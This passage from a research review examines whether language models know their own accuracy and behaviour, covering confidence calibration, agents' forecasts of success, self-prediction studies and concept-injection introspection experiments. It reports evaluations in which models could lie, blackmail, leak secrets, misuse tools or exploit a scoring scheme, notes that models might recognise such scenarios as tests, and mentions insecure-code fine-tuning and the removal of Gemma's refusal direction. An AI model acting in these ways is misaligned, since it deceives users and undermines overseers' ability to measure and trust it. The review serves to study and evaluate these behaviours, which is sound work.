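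In other tests, stated confidence was almost constant. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol gave 123 answers with a stated confidence of at least 90%. Its confidence in those answers averaged 98.5%, but 82.9% were right. That average implies about two wrong answers, and there were 21. Claude Fable 5's stated confidence varied more.

A low calibration error can be just as uninformative when success is rare. *TCSAlgBench* (2026) asked models to prove research-level results in theoretical computer science and to state their confidence. Claude Opus 4.8 had calibration errors of 1.7 to 2.5 points, but a separate verifier accepted only about 2% of its proofs. A model could achieve the same error by stating a confidence of a few percent every time, without identifying any good proofs. GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate rose from 15.6% at its second-highest reasoning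 setting to 18.1% at its highest, but its calibration error also rose, from 4.3 points to 10.8.

On some tasks, a model's confidence has little relation to whether it is right, or is higher when it is wrong. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six models on the question in its title. The models' average confidence ranged from 62% to 88%, but each model's confidence was a poor guide to which of its answers were right. The correlation was 0.12 for Fable 5, and Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 were more confident when they were wrong. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) found a similar reversal in four families of open models, which were most confident about invented facts. Their AUROC was between 0.28 and 0.36, compared with 0.94 for Claude Sonnet 5's stated confidence on trivia. The studies used different models and different questions, so they don't isolate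 the effect of either, but they show that a good result on trivia is not enough to justify trusting a model's confidence on other tasks.

### Agents' forecasts of their own success

An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. Its operator would like to know its chance of success before paying for the work. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) asked three open models to forecast, from the task description alone, their chance of success on terminal tasks, which involve typing commands to configure systems, repair code or process data. The table shows each model's success rate and its overconfidence, which is its average forecast minus its success rate, in percentage points.

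| Model | Success, easier tasks | Overconfidence | Success, harder tasks | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 72.8% | 13 | 62.3% | 15 |
| Tmax-9B | 55.1% | 22 | 31.5% | 24 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42.0% | 38 | 21.6% | 41 |

GLM-5.2 is much larger than the other two models, which are small enough to run on a personal device. On the easier tasks, the figures imply that GLM-5.2 forecast an average success rate of about 86%, Tmax-9B 77% and the weakest model 80%, although the weakest model succeeded less often than Tmax-9B. Small models are cheap to run, but an operator who relied on their forecasts would hand too few tasks to a stronger model.

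More capable agents have also been overconfident. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on 100 difficult software repairs. Before starting work, Gemini estimated its chance of success at 99% on average, but it succeeded on 22% of the tasks. The other two models' forecasts distinguished successes from failures somewhat better than chance, with AUROCs of 0.62 and 0.64, though the margins of error extended down to about 0.5, the level expected by chance.

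In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) tested whether language models forecast their own success better as they work through a task. They asked ten models for a new forecast after every tool call on 499 software tasks. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve, which at first improved discrimination. It then rose slowly on tasks they went on to fail, until discrimination was worse than at the start. GPT-4o was the only model whose overconfidence fell substantially.

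Kaddour and colleagues found that average confidence fell during the work. They had a separate agent, running on the same model, read the record at three points and estimate the chance of success:

| Model | Forecast at 25% of steps | At 50% | At 75% | Actual success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 67% | 63% | 47% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% | 80% | 67% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 58% | 37% | 17% | 27% |

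The different set-up may explain the disagreement, since the separate agent's instructions mentioned signs of confusion and the agent had not chosen the steps itself. The models and tasks also differed. Confidence fell about as much on attempts that succeeded as on those that failed, so an operator who stopped attempts when it fell would have stopped both kinds. By the last check, Claude's average forecast was within 10 points of the truth, but its AUROC had dropped from 0.62 to 0.52.

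The number of steps an agent has taken can be a good predictor of failure, because failed attempts are often long. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) found that agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the number of steps taken so far. They also found that averaging over all stages of an attempt can hide overconfidence that appears only late.

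These forecasts can affect what an agent does. In another experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered models a series of nine contracts, each paying $1 for a working program and charging $1 for a failed one, so accepting a contract makes money on average only if the chance of success is above 50%. The researchers chose tasks so that each model could solve half of them. The models' choices were roughly rational given their stated probabilities, but those probabilities were too high, so many models accepted too many contracts. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned from its failures and came to accept about half of the contracts, while GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and made almost no profit.

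Not all newer agents are overconfident. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) reports a small preliminary study in which agents scored their own finished work. GPT-5.6 Sol scored itself too high, but Claude Opus 5 usually scored itself too low.

### Training agents on eventual outcomes

An agent can learn from the results of its forecasts. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on household tasks in a text-based simulation. At each step, the agent stated its confidence that the whole attempt would succeed. After the attempt, every step received a reward based on

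1 − (c − y)²,

where c is the stated confidence and y is the final outcome, 1 or 0. If the true chance of success is 20%, stating 20% earns 0.84 on average and stating 50% earns 0.75, so this part of the reward favours an honest figure. (Hathidara also added a small reward for keeping the figures spread out.)

The calibration error fell from 42 points to between 5 and 12, depending on the version of the reward. Most of this drop came from the agent learning that success was rare. Only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful attempts, and the agent's average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%. An agent that always stated 5.7% would have had a calibration error near zero and a Brier score of 0.054, compared with 0.044 to 0.054 for the trained agents.

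Hathidara tested separately whether the agent could predict which tasks would fail and which attempts at the same task would fail. Before training, the agent's confidence at the first step was almost uninformative (AUROC 0.56). After training, the AUROC was between 0.64 and 0.70, so the agent could recognise some difficult tasks at the outset. When Hathidara compared successful and failed attempts at the same task, the early AUROC was 0.61 before training and between 0.59 and 0.66 afterwards, with no reliable improvement. Such an agent could help an operator decide which tasks to give to a person, but would be less help in deciding when to abandon an attempt. In a second simulated environment, the trained agent became better at distinguishing successful attempts from failed ones, but only in the first few steps.

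The effect of such training may also depend on how familiar the questions are. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy* (2026) found that trained confidence followed accuracy on questions close to the training data. On more distant questions, it followed how consistently the model gave the same answer. A model that consistently gives the same wrong answer to such a question would therefore report high confidence, as with the unanimous wrong answers in the trivia test.

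### Self-knowledge or a sense of difficulty

A model can forecast its own accuracy well without having information about itself. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) points out that a model can become more reliable by stating lower confidence on questions that look hard. An outsider who saw only the question could do the same.

Two of the terminal tasks show why the difference matters. On a task involving a login system, Qwen3.5-9B and GLM-5.2 each forecast an 88% chance of success. GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts, close to its forecast, but Qwen3.5-9B failed all 32. On the other task, Qwen3.5-9B forecast 18% and succeeded once in 32 attempts, while GLM-5.2 forecast 96% and succeeded 29 times. Both models seem to have judged the login task easy, whereas their forecasts for the other task fit their own abilities. Two tasks are too few to establish a pattern.

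A better test compares each model with an outside predictor. Researchers record which questions models A and B answer correctly, then have each model predict both records. If the models have privileged access to their own abilities, each should predict its own record better than the other model does. If A predicts both records better, A may simply be the stronger predictor.

In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) ran this test with Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B on a broad set of exam questions. When the models could see the answers, Qwen was better at judging both models' answers, probably because it knew more about the subjects. When they saw only the questions, neither model had an advantage in predicting itself. Llama predicted its own successes with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's with 78.2%.

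Those two figures are weaker evidence than they look. Llama answered 78.3% of the questions correctly, so always predicting "correct" would have done about as well. But Xiao and colleagues found the same pattern with other models and without special training. They also trained a much smaller model on the past results of eight models, and it predicted Llama3-70B's correctness better than Llama's own confidence did, with an AUROC 0.265 higher.

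Moran and Whiting asked 20 models, up to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, whether they could answer each of several hundred or more questions from six benchmarks. On factual questions, the models largely agreed about which were harder and differed mainly in how hard a question had to be before they said no. When one model said yes and another said no, the model that said yes was barely more likely to answer correctly, once the researchers adjusted for overall success rates. Mathematics seemed to be an exception, but the reasoning models were trying to solve those problems before they replied. Yes-or-no replies don't record degrees of confidence, so this method could miss a small amount of self-knowledge.

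This shared scale differs from difficulty for people. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) found that models' ratings of question difficulty barely predicted which questions they themselves got wrong, with an AUROC of about 0.55.

All these experiments measure what a model can express in its output, with or without training. They do not show whether its activations contain private information about its chances of being right that the output does not use. Confidence based on how hard a question looks may be enough for someone deciding which answers to check, but it would be much less useful for detecting a fault in one particular model. If an update damaged a model's arithmetic, the sums would look as easy as before, and this kind of confidence would stay high. Rerunning a set of sums with known answers would reveal the damage.

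## Testing whether a language model can predict its own behaviour

A model's stated confidence applies to one answer or one task. Someone about to let a model handle customer accounts also wants to know how it tends to behave, such as how often it abandons a correct answer when a user objects. Measuring this takes many trial runs, and some situations are too expensive or dangerous to stage. Asking the model is much easier, but its reply is useful only if it contains information about that particular model.

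### Why accuracy alone proves nothing

As with forecasts of accuracy, the test is whether a model predicts its own behaviour better than an outside predictor that has the same information. Suppose a model refuses 90 of 100 dubious requests. If it forecasts a refusal every time, it will be right 90 times, but so will anyone who assumes that AI assistants usually refuse. The model might also identify some of the ten exceptions, but perhaps only because those requests would look harmless to any reader.

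*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) defines introspection by comparing two models. A model's correct report of a fact about itself counts as introspection if a stronger model, given the first model's training data and the same question, does not report that fact correctly. "I am GPT-4o" would probably fail this test, because the name is likely to appear in the model's training data or instructions. "I am bad at 3-digit multiplication" could pass, unless the training data included many corrections of the model's multiplication, from which the stronger model could draw the same conclusion.

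### Self-trained and cross-trained models

Binder and colleagues asked models to predict features of their own replies. A typical question quoted the opening of a sentence, such as "Near the summits of Mount", and asked for the second character of the model's continuation. If the model continues with "Fuji" when the researchers run it on that opening alone, the correct answer is "u". The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning first.

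Before fine-tuning, the models did about as well as always giving the most common answer. The researchers then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, and GPT-4o on the same number of examples of Llama's behaviour. They also repeated this with the two models' roles swapped. They tested the models on prompts from datasets not used in training.

| Model whose behaviour is forecast | Accuracy of its own forecasts | Accuracy of the other model's forecasts |
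|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% |

Each model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did, so a difference in general ability cannot explain the result. A shortage of data does not explain it either, because GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama's behaviour levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples.

Two further results strengthen the case. The training examples contained only each model's most likely reply, yet the self-trained models also learned something about the probabilities of their replies. If a model asked to name an animal answers "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%, it should forecast a 70% chance that the second letter is "a". On a test of this kind, self-trained Llama's probabilities were off by 8.7 points on average, compared with 21.3 for the cross-trained model. In the second experiment, Binder and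 colleagues fine-tuned the self-trained GPT-4o again on 1,000 replies from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The new examples changed its behaviour but contained no forecasts. On prompts where its reply had changed, its forecasts matched the new reply 35.4% of the time and the old one 21.7% of the time.

But the ability was narrow. The models did no better than always guessing the most common answer when predicting the tone of a film review they would write, or the name of the main character in a story. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model predicts its behaviour by internally working out its reply and then extracting the requested property, which would be feasible for one word but not for a whole review. The self-trained models also had no advantage in predicting whether they would change an answer when asked "Are you sure?", the question closest to what a user might want to know. Llama predicted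 its own behaviour on this question with 74.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 76.5%.

### Habits and preferences acquired in fine-tuning

Betley and colleagues studied broader habits. Their models trained to seek risk could describe that tendency, although no training example had described it. Models fine-tuned to write insecure code could also state that their code was insecure. The researchers asked these questions without showing the models any examples of their choices, so the models could not have inferred the habits from such examples.

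A model trained to write unsafe code might still learn to describe this habit without examining itself. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, point out that pretraining text may already link unsafe code with statements about writing it. Training a model to produce such code could then make it more likely to produce those statements too.

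Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, made this explanation much less likely by training in preferences that no text would link to a description. They invented 100 agents, each with one kind of decision to make. "Macbeth" chose between condos and "Thor" between refrigerators, and in each case the two options differed on the same five attributes. Every attribute had a random weight between −100 and +100, and the agent chose the option with the higher score,

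score = Σ (weight of attribute i × value of attribute i).

Suppose an agent choosing between two condos gives natural light a weight of 80 and size a weight of −40, and the condos are otherwise equal. A condo with 0.5 for light and 0.5 for size scores 20, while one with 0.4 for light and 0.1 for size scores 28. The agent therefore picks the darker, smaller condo, which few people would guess.

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each agent, without showing the models the weights. They then used each model's later choices to estimate the weights it was using. In separate conversations, they asked the models to imagine making a decision and to state how heavily they were weighing each attribute. The table shows the correlation between the stated and estimated weights. A correlation of 1 means that the two sets of numbers rise and fall exactly together, and 0 means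 that there is no such relation.

| Correlation of stated weights with weights used | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, never trained on the choices | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Model trained on the choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Also trained to report the weights of other agents | 0.74 | 0.75 |

A correlation of 0.54 accounts for about 29% of the variation in the weights, so the reports were informative but rough. After the extra training, the correlation approached about 0.80, the best result that Plunkett and colleagues cite for people.

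The extra training also improved reports about preferences that the researchers had not trained in, such as which cereal the model would choose for Jean Valjean. The correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. This result is more useful than the one for trained-in preferences, since developers mostly want to know about tendencies they did not intend, but it is weaker evidence of self-knowledge. Another model would probably make similar choices, and Plunkett and colleagues did not test how well an outsider could guess the weights.

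Even the reports of random weights do not establish privileged access as Binder and colleagues define it, because an outsider with the training choices could estimate the weights using ordinary statistics.

### Testing grammar against a near-twin

Song and colleagues also question the comparison between self-trained and cross-trained models. Llama and GPT-4o differ in their training data and design, which might make each bad at predicting the other even if neither has special access to itself. A fairer test would compare a model's predictions about itself with those made about it by an almost identical model.

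They built such a comparison from 21 open models, which included copies of the same model trained from different random starting points. For each pair of sentences, one grammatical and the other not, they calculated a model's actual preference from the probabilities it gave them:

preference = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2).

The researchers then asked the model which of two sentences was better English and measured how strongly it favoured each answer. If a model has privileged access to its own probabilities, its answers should match those probabilities better than they match the probabilities of a very similar model.

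The models usually identified the grammatical sentence, whether measured by their answers or by their probabilities. But on the 294 pairs that produced some disagreement among models or methods, a model's answers correlated only weakly with its own probabilities, never above 0.25, and about as well with those of a nearly identical model. A second experiment, which asked which of two words better continued a passage, gave the same result, even for strings of random words, where no correct answer could influence both measurements.

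This is good evidence that a model's verbal judgements about language do not come from reading its own probabilities. It is weaker evidence about self-knowledge in general, because the questions were about English, not the model. A person asked whether a sentence is grammatical may also give the textbook answer instead of reporting what they would say. The models had not been trained to predict their own behaviour either, and Binder and colleagues had found little ability to do so without that training.

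### Inferring a setting from the text

The dispute over whether models can report their sampling temperature also depends on what an outsider could infer. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comsa and Shanahan describe a Google Gemini model that wrote a short poem about elephants and claimed to have read it aloud several times while revising it. They dismiss this claim as an imitation of how human writers describe their work. But they accept a Gemini model's correct report of its temperature as a minimal case of introspection, because the temperature affects the style of the text and the model infers the temperature from that style.

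Their examples were meant to illustrate the concept, not to measure accuracy. One model, asked directly to estimate its temperature, denied having one. They acknowledge that any language model could take over another's conversation and continue as if it had written the earlier replies. An outside model can therefore make the same inference from the same text. In the temperature experiment by Song and colleagues, the model that had written a sentence had no advantage over an outside model.

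### Twelve models and nine tests of behaviour

*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) is the most extensive test of the question that users actually ask. It compares models' forecasts of their own behaviour with their measured behaviour on nine evaluations. Seven covered demographic bias, misuse of tools under pressure, knowledge, giving in to users, exploiting a scoring scheme, lying, and scenarios in which a model could blackmail someone or leak secrets. The other two used a simulated airline help desk, where the model could break booking policy or pass the customer to a person. The study tested six small or mid-sized models, plus Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each with reasoning switched on and off, for a total of twelve entries.

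Each evaluation consists of many conditions. In the test of giving in, each condition is an exam subject. Blandfort and Pawar measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer in that subject after the user insisted on a wrong one, and the model forecast this rate for each subject. They scored the forecasts by their correlation with the measured rates, so to score well a model had to recognise in which subjects it was more likely to give in. Llama 3.3 70B forecast 0% for every subject, which scores zero.

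They asked the same questions in several ways, varying how much the predictor knew and whom the question was about. The figures are correlations averaged over all the evaluations and models.

| Information supplied | Model asked about itself | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | +0.04 | +0.16 when asked about AI agents in general |
| The model's measured behaviour in other conditions | +0.19 | +0.28 when Claude Sonnet 4 read the same record |
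| The exact test items | +0.24 | +0.28 when asked about AI agents in general |
| The exact test items | +0.24 | +0.35 from the average of other models' forecasts about themselves |

More information improved the predictions, but asking the model about itself did not. With the exact items, removing "you" from the question made no detectable difference, since the gap between +0.24 and +0.28 is within the margin of error. Even the best of these correlations, +0.35, accounts for only about 12% of the variation in behaviour. The average measured behaviour of the other models predicted a model's own behaviour better, with a correlation of +0.53, and this method asked no questions.

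The +0.35 is weaker evidence against self-knowledge than it looks, because averaging several forecasts cancels some of their individual errors. A more direct check compares each model's forecasts with every model's behaviour. Forecasts correlated at +0.27 with the behaviour of the model that made them and at +0.25 with that of other models. The gap should have been far larger than 0.02 if the forecasts contained much information about the individual model.

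Unless the models really behave differently from one another, such a test cannot detect self-knowledge. Blandfort and Pawar therefore estimated how much of the measurable variation in a model's behaviour was specific to that model, using

model-specific share = 1 − (r / c)²,

where r is the correlation between the model's behaviour and the average behaviour of the others, and c is the highest correlation that noise in the measurements would allow. If r is 0.6 and c is 0.9, the share is 56%. On the knowledge test it was only about 4%, since models tend to find the same subjects hard. It was highest on the bias test and the two airline tests.

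On the bias test, forecasts scored +0.26 whether the model was asked about itself or about agents in general. On the airline tests, forecasts scored higher when the model was asked about itself, at +0.11 against −0.09 for breaking policy and +0.22 against +0.02 for passing the customer on. This could reflect a little self-knowledge, but each airline score rests on only seven conditions per model, and other models' forecasts did as well or better. The models also had to forecast each long conversation from its opening alone.

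### How "you" changes the answer

The word "you" had one clear effect. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models that saw only a description forecast rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. The gap was 9 points when models saw the exact items. On the knowledge test, where a high rate is good, models forecast higher rates for themselves. Blandfort and Pawar added this comparison after seeing the test results, so its findings are less secure than those from the comparisons they had planned.

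Part of the reason seems to be that the same model tends to answer a question about itself with a rule, such as "I would not", and a question about other agents with an estimated frequency. When the researchers changed only the subject of the final question, 72% of forecasts were exactly zero for "you", compared with 49% for agents in general. On the test of misusing tools under pressure, forecasts based only on a description were 42 points too low on average.

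Correlation cannot be used to test a model's forecasts of its own behaviour when that behaviour never varies. In the blackmail and leaking scenarios, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 took no harmful action in any of the 24 conditions, each of which was run 20 times. Blandfort and Pawar therefore had to exclude these results, although a forecast of 0% would have been correct. They also could not rule out that the models recognised the scenarios as tests. Some models may be right when they say they would not misbehave, but models that do misbehave give the same answer.

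When developers cannot test a model in a situation directly, Blandfort and Pawar recommend using measured results from a similar model, or showing the model the exact situation and asking what AI agents in general would do. Either method gives at least as much information as asking the model about itself, and is less biased in the model's favour.

### Whether larger models know themselves better

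Larger models did not forecast themselves detectably better. On the four evaluations that allowed a fair comparison, the frontier models scored 0.02 higher than the smaller models when forecasting from a description (margin of error −0.12 to +0.17), so a modest improvement is still possible. With the exact items, the frontier models averaged +0.36 and the smaller ones +0.32, but the frontier models' forecasts fitted the smaller models' behaviour about as well as they fitted the frontier models' own behaviour.

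Reasoning before answering helped two of the three frontier models predict their own behaviour when they saw the exact items. It also improved their forecasts about agents in general, which suggests that the models were analysing the items rather than examining themselves.

### Training a model on its own record

Ordinary training does not reward a model for keeping track of its own tendencies, so the obvious remedy is to train it on a record of them. Blandfort and Pawar tried this with four open models. They measured how strongly each model tended to answer "yes" regardless of the question, a tendency that varies considerably between models. They then fine-tuned each model to state its own rates of answering "yes" and tested it on 40 kinds of question left out of the training.

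The difficulty is that fine-tuning can change the behaviour along with the description. The researchers therefore measured each model's behaviour again after training and compared its forecasts with both the new behaviour and the old:

| Model | Before training, forecast vs behaviour | After training, forecast vs new behaviour | After training, forecast vs old behaviour | Average change in behaviour |
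|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.05 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −0.17 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.04 |

All four models predicted their own behaviour better after training. Blandfort and Pawar warn that a trained model may partly describe its behaviour before training, with Llama as their main example. Judging by their figures, Qwen is a better example, because its forecasts matched its old behaviour more closely than its new behaviour. Llama's behaviour changed most, but its forecasts matched the new behaviour better. A developer who checked either model's forecasts only against the record of its old behaviour would get the wrong accuracy. Training again on a record of the new behaviour might help, but it could also change the behaviour again, so the process ends only if the changes become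 small.

Training can also make a model easier for everyone to predict. On the bias test, Gemma's forecasts from a description improved by 0.41 after training. But the average behaviour of other models also predicted Gemma's behaviour better, by 0.12, because training had made Gemma more typical. Only the remaining 0.29 could reflect self-knowledge. All four models had some gain left after this correction, though Qwen's was only 0.07. There was no consistent gain on the knowledge test or the test of giving in to users.

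Blandfort and Pawar also trained models the way Binder and colleagues had, using 30,000 questions about single replies. Accuracy on new questions rose from 45.8% to 73.6% for Llama and from 34.2% to 70.2% for a smaller Qwen model. The models' forecasts of their general tendencies hardly improved. For forecasts made from a description, the correlation rose from +0.18 to +0.19 for Llama and from +0.13 to +0.20 for Qwen. Success at predicting the next reply is therefore no reason to trust a model's account of how it usually behaves.

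Instead of changing the model, a developer can give it the record to read. In the main study, this raised the correlation from +0.04 to +0.19, but models learned no more from their own records than from other models'. The useful information was in the record, and an outside analyst could read it at least as well.

### Single replies and general tendencies

Blandfort and Pawar suggest why a model can get better at predicting a single reply without getting better at predicting how often it behaves a certain way. When a model computes a reply, its activations already contain information about that reply, so training only has to connect this information to a different output. But how often the model gives in to users across thousands of conversations is a consequence of its weights that shows up only over many runs, not in any one set of activations. A model asked about this rate has to answer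 from something else, possibly what its training text says about how AI assistants behave.

One of their checks supports the first half of this account. They showed models the exact questions from the knowledge test and asked how well another, named model would do. The forecasts correlated at +0.28 with the forecasting model's own results and at +0.21 with the named model's. The models seem to have tried the questions themselves and reported how they did, even when asked about another model. The advantage that Binder and colleagues found could arise in the same way, even if the model has no description of itself to consult. The advantage also doesn't appear in every task. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) found none in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, where they trained models to predict how edits to a prompt would change their behaviour.

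The results of Betley and colleagues are harder to explain, because risk-seeking is a general tendency and the models could report it. The most likely difference is in how the models acquired the tendency. Training on thousands of examples of the same habit may also teach a model to describe that habit, as Plunkett and colleagues suggest for their decision weights. An ordinary assistant's readiness to give in comes from a mixture of training that nobody designed to teach a single habit. If this is right, asking a newly fine-tuned model about itself could reveal an unintended slant in its training examples, while asking an ordinary assistant the same question would mostly produce a description of AI assistants in general.

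This explanation is still a hypothesis. Blandfort and Pawar propose testing it by having a model write out its reply to each test item before making a forecast. This would show whether models can simulate themselves but only do so when told to. They also propose training a probe to predict a model's rates from its activations. If the probe succeeded where the model's own forecasts failed, the information would be present in the activations but missing from the model's answers.

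## Testing whether a language model can report changes to its activations

A model can describe its own habits correctly just because its training text described similar models. Researchers can rule out that explanation by changing the model's activations without changing its text. If the report then changes, the cause must be inside the model. Lindsey introduced this test, called concept injection, on Anthropic's Claude models, and other groups have since run it on open models, whose activations anyone can record and edit.

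Engineers test a machine's diagnostics in much the same way. The Deep Space 1 team fed the spacecraft's software false readings that imitated a stuck switch. Because they had chosen the fault, they could check whether the software's diagnosis was correct.

### How researchers plant a concept

To plant the concept of bread, a researcher first gives a language model the request "Tell me about bread" and records its activations at one layer, at the last token before the reply. The researcher repeats this with many other words in place of "bread", then subtracts the average of those recordings from the bread recording to remove what such requests have in common. The result is a list of numbers, v, that represents bread as opposed to other topics.

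In a new conversation, the researcher changes the activations h at the same layer to

h + α·v,

where α (alpha) sets the strength of the addition. Lindsey added the vector at every token from just before the question to the end of the reply. The text the model reads stays exactly as it was.

That text states that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into the model's network and will do so on half of the trials. The model must then report whether it detects a thought and, if so, what the thought is about. Control trials use the same text with nothing injected to measure the false-alarm rate, as tests on a healthy pump would. A second language model scores the replies. A reply succeeds only if it makes sense and reports detecting a thought before it names the injected concept. Without the rule about order, a model could mention bread first and then infer from its own words that the injected thought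 was about bread.

The comparison with machines is weaker in two ways. First, valves stick in ordinary use, whereas nobody has shown that a model's activations shift towards "bread" spontaneously. Second, the added vector also passes through the parts of the model that write the report. If an engineer tested a warning light by raising the voltage across the whole control panel, the light might come on even with the diagnostic circuit disconnected. Several objections to concept injection are essentially that something similar happens in language models.

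### What Lindsey found in Claude

Lindsey tested nine production versions of Claude. The best, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 (both from 2025), succeeded on about 20% of trials when Lindsey added the vector about two-thirds of the way through the model at a suitable strength. This is a best case, because Lindsey chose the layer and strength after trying many. Among the other versions, the more capable ones did not clearly do better. In 100 control trials, no production model claimed to detect a thought.

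The failures varied with the vector's strength. Models usually denied detecting weak vectors, while strong ones dominated the reply. For example, a model given "vegetables" wrote that fruits and vegetables were good for it. In one trial, a model given "ocean" denied detecting anything and added that the ocean remained calm. In another, the model began to deny detecting a thought, wrote "amphitheaters" mid-sentence and then reversed its answer. The scoring rule excludes this reversal because the model inferred the thought from its own text.

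A different part of the design addresses each of Lindsey's four conditions for introspection:

| Condition | What it requires | How the experiment addresses it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The report is true | The model must name the planted concept |
| Grounding | The report would change if the state did | Control trials use the same text |
| Internality | The state does not reach the report through text already written | The model must say yes before mentioning the concept |
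| Metacognitive representation | The model registers the fact about its state before reporting it | The question asks whether a thought is present, not only what it is about |

The wording of the question matters for the last condition. A vector that pushes the model towards the word "bread" could by itself produce "I am thinking about bread", but it would less easily produce "yes, I detect an injected thought", because that answer seems to require the model to also recognise that something is there.

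The explanation at the start of the prompt greatly affects the results. When Lindsey left it out and asked Opus 4.1 whether it was experiencing anything unusual, only 2 of 50 replies suggested any awareness of the planted concept. A user who asks a model whether it is working normally is asking a similar question, also without the explanation.

Another of Lindsey's experiments shows how a false internal record can produce a false report. Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's side of a conversation. When asked about the word, the model reported that it was an accident. When Lindsey also added the vector for "bread" to the activations that came before the word, the model reported that the word was intended. The report therefore depended on the model's earlier activations and not just on the text, which is good evidence of grounding. But the report was false,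 because the model had not produced the word.

### From a planted vector to a "yes"

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Macar, Yang and colleagues including Lindsey traced how the vector leads to the answer in Google's Gemma 3 27B. They used transcoders, which are trained separately to approximate parts of a model. Transcoders break the model's computation into features, each of which responds to a recognisable pattern.

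In the layers just after the injection, the researchers found hundreds of thousands of features that they call evidence carriers. Each becomes more active the further the activations move in the direction that feature responds to. Later layers contain gate features, which make the model more likely to answer "no". These gates are active in runs without an injection, and the model answers that it detects nothing. When there is an injection, the evidence carriers suppress the gates, so the model can answer "yes". Resetting the leading gates to their normal values during runs with an injection reduced detection from 39.5% to 10.1%.

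This arrangement seems to come from post-training. Before post-training, Gemma reported a planted thought in 42.3% of runs with unaltered activations and in about the same share of runs with altered ones, so its answers didn't show whether a thought had been planted. In OLMo 3.1 32B, another open model, the ability to detect planted thoughts appeared after developers trained it on pairs of better and worse replies, but not after they trained it only to imitate good ones.

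Post-training may also reduce detection by teaching models to deny that they have thoughts. Macar and colleagues tested this by removing the direction in Gemma's activations that drives refusals. At one injection strength, the detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and the share of altered runs in which the model also named the concept rose from 4.6% to 24.1%. The false alarm rate rose from 0% to 7.3%.

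Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, found a similar hidden signal in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. They added a concept vector to the model's activations during the first exchange of a conversation and removed it before asking about it, so only traces in the stored activations remained. With a plain question, the probability of "yes" was 0.2% in clean runs and 0.3% in altered ones. But when the researchers decoded the later layers as if each were the last, "yes" was far more likely in altered runs, though this signal faded in the final two or three layers. Adding a document that explained how a model might detect such traces raised the probability of "yes" to 39.9% in altered runs but only 0.8% in clean ones.

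An explanation does not always make models more accurate. The most accurate prompt in that study asked vaguely whether some concept seemed salient and came with meaningless filler text. The explanatory document lowered Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy from 75% to 38%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

### What a report is worth when alterations are rare

Macar and colleagues call the rise in false alarms to 7.3% modest. In their test it was, because the researchers altered half of the runs, and at that rate a report from the modified Gemma would be right about 90% of the time. If only 1 run in 100 were altered, the base-rate formula from the pump example would give

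P(altered | report) = (0.638 × 0.01) / (0.638 × 0.01 + 0.073 × 0.99) ≈ 0.08,

so about 92% of the reports would be false.

Lindsey's models gave no false alarms in 100 control trials, which is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%. At that rate, with 20% detection and 1 run in 100 altered, a report of an alteration would be correct about 6% of the time. If the model reported nothing, the probability of an alteration would fall only from 1% to 0.8%. To support a useful alarm for rare events, researchers would need thousands of unaltered runs with varied prompts, and few of these studies have them.

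### Whether an injection simply favours "yes"

A planted vector disturbs everything the model computes afterwards, so it might make the model more likely to answer "yes" to any question. Lindsey checked this by planting the same vectors while asking unrelated questions whose answer was no, and Claude did not say yes more often. *Introspection or entropy?*, an online post that repeats the experiment on 14 open models, objects that counting answers can miss an increase in the probability of "yes".

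An invented example shows why. Suppose a vector adds 3 to the log-odds of yes,

log (P(yes) / P(no)),

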